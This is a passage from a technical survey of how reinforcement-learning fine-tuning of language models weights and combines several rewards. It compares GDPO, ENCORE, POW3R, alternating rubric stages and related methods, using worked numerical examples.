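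On four programming tests with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of test cases passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and stayed within the length limit more often. These experiments used only rewards computed by software, so the results support standardising explicit scores, but don't test the method on a rule combined with a preference reward model.

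#### What standardising costs

Giving each reward the same spread penalizes rare failures heavily, as it did with Sparrow's rules. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one answer, a correct one, exceeds the length limit. The table shows GDPO values before the batch step.

| Answer | GRPO on the plain sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short (7 answers) | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Wrong and short (8 answers) | −0.88 | −0.74 |
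| Correct but too long (1 answer) | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GDPO discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one. This is consistent with its very low rates of over-long answers, but few developers would deliberately penalize length more heavily than errors.

Standardising preserves the rule's influence when preference scores vary widely, but weakens it when they barely vary. For example, if the preference scores of A, B, C and D were 0.006, 0.002, −0.002 and −0.006, standardising would produce exactly the same totals as in the first table. A would still outrank D, even though A breaks the rule, D keeps it, and their preference scores differ by only 0.012. The plain sum would rank both rule-keeping responses far above the other two.

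*RAGEN-2* (2026), on training language models as agents, shows why this is also a statistical problem. When the algorithm divides a reward by its standard deviation, the minimum noise in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum if everything else stays the same. The proof covers one reward per prompt, but GDPO does the same division for each part of the reward.

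Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses this to stabilise rewards that barely vary within a group, but the constant only helps if it is large relative to the remaining spread. A developer could instead set a minimum for the standard deviation, such as 0.5 preference points, below which differences count as noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also keeps small differences small, but it lets the balance vary between prompts again.

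*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which discards the size of reward-model scores and keeps only how they rank the responses in a group. This prevents one extreme score from dominating, and it suits reward models trained on comparisons. But a response that barely outscores the next one gets the same credit as one that outscores it by a lot.

#### When changing the weight does little

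Liu and colleagues also tried to prioritise correctness over length by reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With the 7B model, the first two reductions hardly changed the share of over-long AIME answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The researchers explain that models tend to maximise an easy reward first, even when it has a lower weight.

The example of 16 answers suggests another reason why GDPO was insensitive to the length weight. The long correct answer gets −2.87 with a weight of 1, −0.94 with 0.5 and +0.03 with 0.25, so training stops discouraging it only at the smallest weight. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO was similarly insensitive.

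Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the same condition resulted in 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% of answers over the limit. Lowering the length weight also had a steadier effect once the condition was in place. Developers can express a priority more directly with such a condition than with a weight.

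### ENCORE: less weight for rules with scattered ratings

Some rules also deserve less weight because their scores are unreliable. *ENCORE* estimates this from the entropy, or spread, of a rule's ratings. If p(z) is the share of responses with rating z, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

Each rule then gets the following weight, with τ set to 2 by default:

weight of rule k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ)

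Suppose two rules are each scored on a five-point scale. Under the first, 90% of responses receive one rating and 10% receive another, so the entropy is 0.33. Under the second, all five ratings are equally common, so the entropy is 1.61. The first rule gets 1.9 times the weight of the second. A smaller τ would widen this gap, and a very large one would make the weights nearly equal.

The evidence for the penalty comes from ten safety rules and about 70,000 pairs of responses. The researchers had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate every response on every rule, then measured how often each rule's ratings favoured the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on the other, and −0.93 on both together.

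These correlations are strong, but they come from only ten rules, and entropy is only a proxy for reliability. Suppose a rule gives every preferred response a 5 and every rejected one a 1. Half its ratings are then 5 and half are 1, the highest possible entropy for two values, yet the rule is always right. The researchers prove that a maximally entropic rule would get almost no weight in training, but their proof rests mainly on the assumption that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher.

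They tested the weights in reward models that have a separate output for each rule. The table gives percentage accuracy on the safety tasks of RewardBench for models built on two existing reward models.

| Method | Built on Skywork | Built on FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| One preference score, same starting model | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Random rule weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal rule weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
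| Weights from a trained network | 86.0 | not reported |
| Entropy penalty | 88.5 | 83.1 |

In the first column, the penalty's 3-point lead over equal weights comes mostly from one task, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. In the second column, random weights beat equal weights by almost 3 points, so the exact weights matter there, and an average over three random draws is an uncertain baseline. The penalty takes little compute and probably helps, but it balances rules only against one another, and the sum includes no separate preference score.

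In this research, a rule is considered good if it agrees with human preference. That makes sense when the rules are meant to predict preference. But a developer who adds a safety rule because people sometimes prefer unsafe answers should not reduce the rule's weight because it conflicts with those preferences.

### Importance and present usefulness

*ENCORE* computes its weights once, but a criterion's usefulness for training changes as the model improves. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI distinguish how much a criterion matters in the final answer from how much the current model can learn from it. If every rollout passes a criterion, or every rollout fails it, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and GRPO subtracts that amount.

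In sampled responses from two untrained models to 1,300 prompts, 17% to 26% of criteria were met every time and 20% to 33% were never met. Between 45% and 51% of the weight within rubric categories therefore lay on criteria that could not affect training at that point. About half of the criteria that people had weighted most heavily also showed no variation.

Their method, POW3R, adjusts the weights after each pass through the training prompts. For a criterion with pass rate p, the main steps are:

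g = √(p(1 − p))

factor = (1 − λ) + λ · g / (weighted average of g in the category)

new weight = human weight × factor

POW3R also limits how far each factor can move from 1 and smooths it over successive passes. It then rescales the weights so that every category, such as accuracy or style, keeps the same total. The next table shows the calculation for one category with λ = 0.5, without the limits and smoothing.

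| Criterion | Human weight | Rollouts that pass | g | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the likely cause | 5 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Advises less caffeine | 3 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.66 | 5.0 |
| Asks about the dose | 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 2.5 |

The first criterion keeps half its weight, so training still penalises the model if it starts failing that criterion again. The penalty is smaller than before until a later pass detects the failures and restores the weight. Every factor starts at 1, so the adjustment has no effect in a run that uses each prompt only once.

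#### What the shift in weight achieves

The researchers trained three models on questions about images and three on medical questions from HealthBench, with three training runs per setting. POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons, though these are not independent because several measure the same model. It also reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. A stronger model from the same family as the training grader scored the test responses, which offers some protection against exploitation of the training grader.

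POW3R's benefit must come mainly from changing the balance among the criteria that vary, from 3:2 to about 2:1 in the example, and from strengthening categories in which few criteria vary. Tyagi and colleagues instead emphasise that POW3R moves weight away from criteria without variation and widens the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%. This explanation is less convincing than the result. If a rubric had only one category, moving weight off constant criteria would multiply the influence of all the others by the same number, and GRPO's division would cancel the effect.

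Other methods change that balance in different directions. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general agents, weights each criterion by how often the model still fails it. The next table shows each criterion's share of the total influence (weight times spread) under each method, for three criteria with equal stated weights. It leaves out POW3R's limits and *CompoWorld*'s smoothing constant.

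| Method | Passes 7 of 8 | Passes 4 of 8 | Passes 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Separate standardising, as in GDPO | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weight by spread, as in POW3R with λ = 1 | 23% | 53% | 23% |
| Weight by failure rate, as in *CompoWorld* | 7% | 43% | 50% |

POW3R gives more weight to criteria that the model meets about half the time, and *CompoWorld* to those it rarely meets. POW3R therefore also raises the weight of a criterion so vague that the grader's verdict is close to a coin toss, since it passes about half the time. *CompoWorld* also raises the weight of a mistaken criterion that good responses usually fail.

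This also helps to reconcile POW3R with *ENCORE*, which lowers the weight of rules whose ratings vary a lot. *ENCORE* measures variation across a whole dataset and treats it as a sign of unreliability, whereas POW3R measures it among responses to one prompt and treats it as a sign that the model can learn from the criterion. Either interpretation could be right for a particcriterion. Grading the same responses several times would help to show which, because real differences between responses would persist while unreliable verdicts would change.

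#### Keeping priorities in order

Adaptive weights can also reverse the developer's priorities. If a mandatory criterion has a weight of 3 and an optional one a weight of 1, halving the first and doubling the second makes the optional one count for more. *MetaRubric* (2026) constrains its adjustments to prevent this. It groups criteria by severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and raises the weight of groups that the model often fails in a separate round of grading. It adjusts weights by group because a criterion written for a single prompt receives too few verdicts to set its own weight reliably.

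Changing a criterion's weight cannot help distinguish between responses that all meet it. *RuACT* (2026) instead makes criteria more specific. For example, "explains the side effects" could become "says which side effects need urgent care".

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a model that treats criteria like exam questions, each with its own difficulty and its own power to distinguish strong responses from weak ones. The model estimates the overall quality that best explains which criteria a response passes and fails. They prove that, under this model, when criteria differ in these properties, no fixed set of weights gives the best signal at every level of quality. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than the usual weighted sum across four datasets, with one training run per method.

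This approach assumes that better responses are more likely to pass every criterion. That assumption can fail for a safety rule when the most helpful response breaks the rule. The method therefore suits criteria that measure a common quality, but it doesn't determine how much safety should count against helpfulness. None of the experiments with adaptive weights described here weighs criteria against a preference reward model.

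### Training on one dimension at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts rubric criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training rewards the model on only one class, and the next stage uses another, instead of adding the rubric's dimensions together.

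Lan trained four sizes of Qwen3 on 4,000 HealthBench examples and tested them on 1,000 others. Both methods made the same number of updates.

| Model | Weighted sum | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Alternating scored 1 to 3 points higher at every size, and each step took about half as long, probably because the grader had fewer criteria to judge. But Qwen3-32B graded both training and test responses, so the main results can't show whether the training grader scores the models higher than another grader would. When Lan trained with a 4B grader instead, that grader scored the finished models at about 0.85, while Qwen3-32B scored them at only 0.63 to 0.66. Alternating still led by 1 to 3 points on Qwen3-32B's scores, whichever grader supplied the reward.

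Lan attributes the improvement to lower variance. Averaging several classes smooths out their differences. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. But the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so a uniformly smaller spread would not weaken the updates.

A simpler explanation is that alternating changes the effective weights. In the weighted sum, classes with more points and more variation have more influence. In the alternating version, every class gets equal time, and GRPO standardises its reward separately. If the updates are small, one cycle should have roughly the same effect as GDPO with equal weights. The main comparison uses only the ordinary weighted sum, so it can't show whether alternating helps beyond standardising each class separately.

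The order of the stages also mattered. Before each stage, Lan tried every class on a small part of the data and continued with the one that gave the best result. Using 30% of the data for this search raised the score to 0.746, from an average of 0.712 for five random orders. The search still chose each class exactly three times over the 15 stages, so the gain came from the order, not from extra training on any class. If the search compared classes using the test questions, part of the gain could come from selecting the order that did best on those questions.

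*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers another argument for judging one criterion at a time. When a judge scores ten equally important criteria together, each contributes a tenth of the verdict, so differences in the other nine can hide a real improvement in one. But a judge that looks at only one criterion can't detect when the others get worse. If it looked only at originality, it would reward a story that became more original and less coherent.

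Lan alternated only among rubric classes, which rarely conflict as sharply as a safety rule and a preference score. With a hybrid reward, a stage of training on the preference score alone could undo what the model learned from the rules, much as such training undid the ideal refusal style in OpenAI's experiments. Shorter stages would limit the damage, and very short ones would bring the method close to training on both scores at once.

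### What each method needs

These methods can also be combined. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* standardises each reward separately, then gradually increases the weight of one during training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts whether coding agents will succeed, replaces the rubric weights suggested by a language model with the weights that best reproduce the ranking of past attempts. It perturbs the scores during fitting so that the weights depend less on errors in individual verdicts.

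The table includes the hinge-loss fit, the decaying holistic weight and the Lagrange multipliers from earlier sections. Its last column separates tests that included a preference score from tests that used only explicit criteria.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails | Tested between explicit criteria and a preference score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | A judgement of how many preference points a rule is worth | The effective balance changes with the spread of the scores | Yes, by OpenAI, with F1 scores close to those of fitted weights |
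| Weights fitted to rankings | Example responses whose correct order is known | New responses can fall outside the range of the examples | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Separate normalisation | A reliable estimate of each score's spread | It magnifies tiny differences and makes rare failures expensive, however minor | Sparrow used it without isolating its effect; Liu and colleagues tested it only among programmed rewards |
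| Scheduled weights or alternating stages | A good guess about when each part should matter | A fixed schedule doesn't respond to the model's behaviour, and a later stage can undo an earlier one | No; the decaying weight applied to a prompted grader's score, and Lan alternated among criteria |
| Adaptive weights | Many verdicts on each criterion or group of criteria | Vague or mistaken criteria can gain weight, and priorities can reverse | No, only among criteria |
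| Constraints with a multiplier | An acceptable violation rate and a reliable measure of violations | The multiplier can overshoot, and an average can hide violations concentrated in one kind of request | Not strictly; Safe RLHF combined two learned scores |
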